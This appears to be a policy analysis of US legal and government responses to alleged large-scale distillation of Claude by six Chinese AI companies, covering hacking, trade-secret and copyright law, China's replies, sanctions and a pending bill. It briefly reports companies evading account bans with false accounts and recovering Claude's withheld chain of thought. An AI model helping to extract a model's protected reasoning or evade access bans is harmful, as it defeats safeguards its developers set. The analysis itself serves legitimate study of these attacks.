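The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information don't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Training a rival model on answers obtained through a valid account therefore probably doesn't break it either.

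Regaining access after the owner has blocked it is more serious. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. Anthropic says that Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, so this claim may fit Alibaba best. A letter telling Alibaba to stop would strengthen the claim, because a user banned under a false name learns only that Anthropic has closed that account.

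### Does anyone own what a model writes?

US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's parameters would qualify, but the companies are accused of using Claude's outputs. Ordinary answers are hard to call secret because Anthropic sells them to anyone in a permitted country. The law also expressly allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions.

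The hidden chain of thought is a better candidate for trade secret protection. Anthropic withholds it and says that four of the six companies found ways to recover it. Misrepresentation counts as an improper way of getting a secret, so the false accounts would weaken a defence of reverse engineering. The companies could reply that Anthropic hasn't kept the chain of thought secret if its own product will write it out for a customer who asks in the right way.

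American courts have sometimes treated the amount taken as important. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes came from an existing database, whereas Claude writes its answers on request.

Anthropic has an even weaker case under copyright law. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that U.S. copyright requires a human author. Nobody at Anthropic writes Claude's answers to a lab's automated questions, so probably no one owns most of that text. Copyright also protects wording, not the skill behind it, and the labs allegedly wanted the skill.

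Fraud and unauthorised access are therefore more promising claims than theft of intellectual property, although American officials usually talk about theft. In a civil suit, the defendants' lawyers could demand to see how Anthropic traces accounts, and a judgment would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. Alibaba would be easier to pursue because its shares trade in New York and it does business in America.

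### China's answer and the double standard

China's Ministry of Commerce first responded on 27 July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot. In the translation published by CSET, the ministry said the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and had "no legal backing". It also argued that the Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument has some force for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, but it doesn't work for teacher models such as GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when Moonshot released K2.

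On 9 September, the day after the advisory, the ministry called distillation "essentially a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, Xinhua reported. Washington agrees with much of this. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and that he objected to large-scale, covert distillation. The ministry is right that no American law forbids distillation as such, but that doesn't make it lawful to open accounts under false names, which neither statement addresses.

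The ministry also said in both statements that American companies distil Chinese models, and accused the United States of a double standard. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is a good test of these claims.

| | Thinking Machines and Kimi K2.5 | The six companies and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| May a customer train a rival model on the outputs? | yes, the licence doesn't forbid it | no |
| May the company use the model at all? | yes, anyone can download it | no, Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies |
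| Did the company hide what it was doing? | no, it disclosed it | yes, according to Anthropic |

K2.5 has the same permissive licence as K2. Moonshot chose those terms, and they allow what Thinking Machines did. So although the technique is the same in both cases, the comparison does not show that Americans do to Chinese companies what they accuse those companies of doing to them.

The ministry could have made a better argument by pointing out that the agencies' list of malicious acts included Moonshot's distillation of GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI's licence allowed. That would be a real double standard, since training on an open-weight model's output is considered ordinary business when Thinking Machines does it.

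Critics also object that American labs trained on other people's work without asking and now want to stop others from training on theirs. They point to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the settlement came to about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works, and also mentions a separate case over scraping Reddit.

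The authors' case helps both sides. Before the settlement, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The legal problem was how Anthropic got the books, which is close to its own complaint about the Chinese labs. This supports the idea that a company can break the law in obtaining material even if training on it is lawful. It also means Anthropic is accusing others of something very like what it paid to settle. The authors had one advantage over Anthropic, because they clearly owned what they had written.

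Some large American companies also worry that the argument could lead to broad restrictions. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial measures, Caixin Global reports. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in opposing broad restrictions.

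### What the United States did to the six

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have punished any of the six companies for distillation. Three of them faced restrictions, but the stated reasons were unrelated to distillation.

| Company | Main federal measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | federal civilian agencies must remove its products (2026) | data security |
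| Moonshot | none reported | – |
| Alibaba | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (June 2026) | alleged military ties |
| MiniMax | none reported | – |
| StepFun | none reported | – |
| Z.AI | Commerce Department's Entity List (January 2025) | helping to modernise China's military |

The order against DeepSeek is the newest. The Department of Homeland Security dated it 24 July but published it only on 20 October. It bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and tells them to remove any they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The department's main worry was that DeepSeek could pass federal users' data to Chinese authorities, and it warned that the models might contain malware. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) points out that the order does not cite the distillation advisory. Agencies had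 60 days to request exceptions. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published.

The ban probably does DeepSeek little harm, because the Commerce Department and the US Navy had already told their staff not to use its models (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*).

Joining Z.AI on the Entity List would hurt DeepSeek more. By June, a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). At that point the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, its longest pause in over a decade (Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary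 Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face listing or financial sanctions (The Express Tribune, 2026). The Commerce Department does not appear to have listed DeepSeek or Moonshot since.

On 19 October, the government announced sanctions against five other companies under a law on trade-secret theft, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The five companies, none of them among the six, were linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that a jury convicted Ding in January of stealing Google's AI secrets and of economic espionage. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

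That law covers companies that knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Officials did not use it against Moonshot. They may have doubted that distillation counts as trade secret theft, or they may have held back for diplomatic reasons, as they did with the Entity List.

A new chip rule could affect all six companies more than any of these measures. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in Thailand in much this way. But the rule limits the companies' own training,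 and if they have fewer chips for reinforcement learning, copying Claude becomes more attractive.

### A memorandum, a bill and talks with Beijing

The White House memorandum of 23 April, known as NSTM-4, imposes no penalties. Kratsios promised in it to share intelligence and help American AI companies develop defences. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, argues that the government still needs specific penalties and should connect distillation to its chip controls. On 5 June the president issued a memorandum telling agencies to work with companies on protecting their models. The September advisory, which included detection methods, carried out part of these plans.

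American companies have been slower to share information with one another, partly because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, limited sharing of information about attacks would probably be legal, but company lawyers will stay cautious until the government confirms this.

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill does the following:

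- It gives the government 180 days to identify the companies that extract American models and the networks that supply them with false accounts.
- It creates a public list of the extractors.
- It makes officials vote on whether to add them to the Entity List.
- It lets the president freeze their assets, but does not require it.

The government would also have to report on how important distillation is to each lab's work. Just Security, which supports the bill, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show this. Asset freezes could cause trouble for American companies that host Chinese models or have built products on them. In April the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

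Talks with China have had no visible effect on the dispute, and neither government has announced an agreement on distillation. The two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI before the advisory came out, and on 20 October China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to make good use of it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The talks may have given the administration a reason to delay penalties.

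The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" in September if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In October, after the DeepSeek order and the trade-secret sanctions, it promised "all necessary measures" but announced none. China had already retaliated in a related dispute in June. Two weeks after the Pentagon put Alibaba on its military list, China barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, including units of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, according to Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026).
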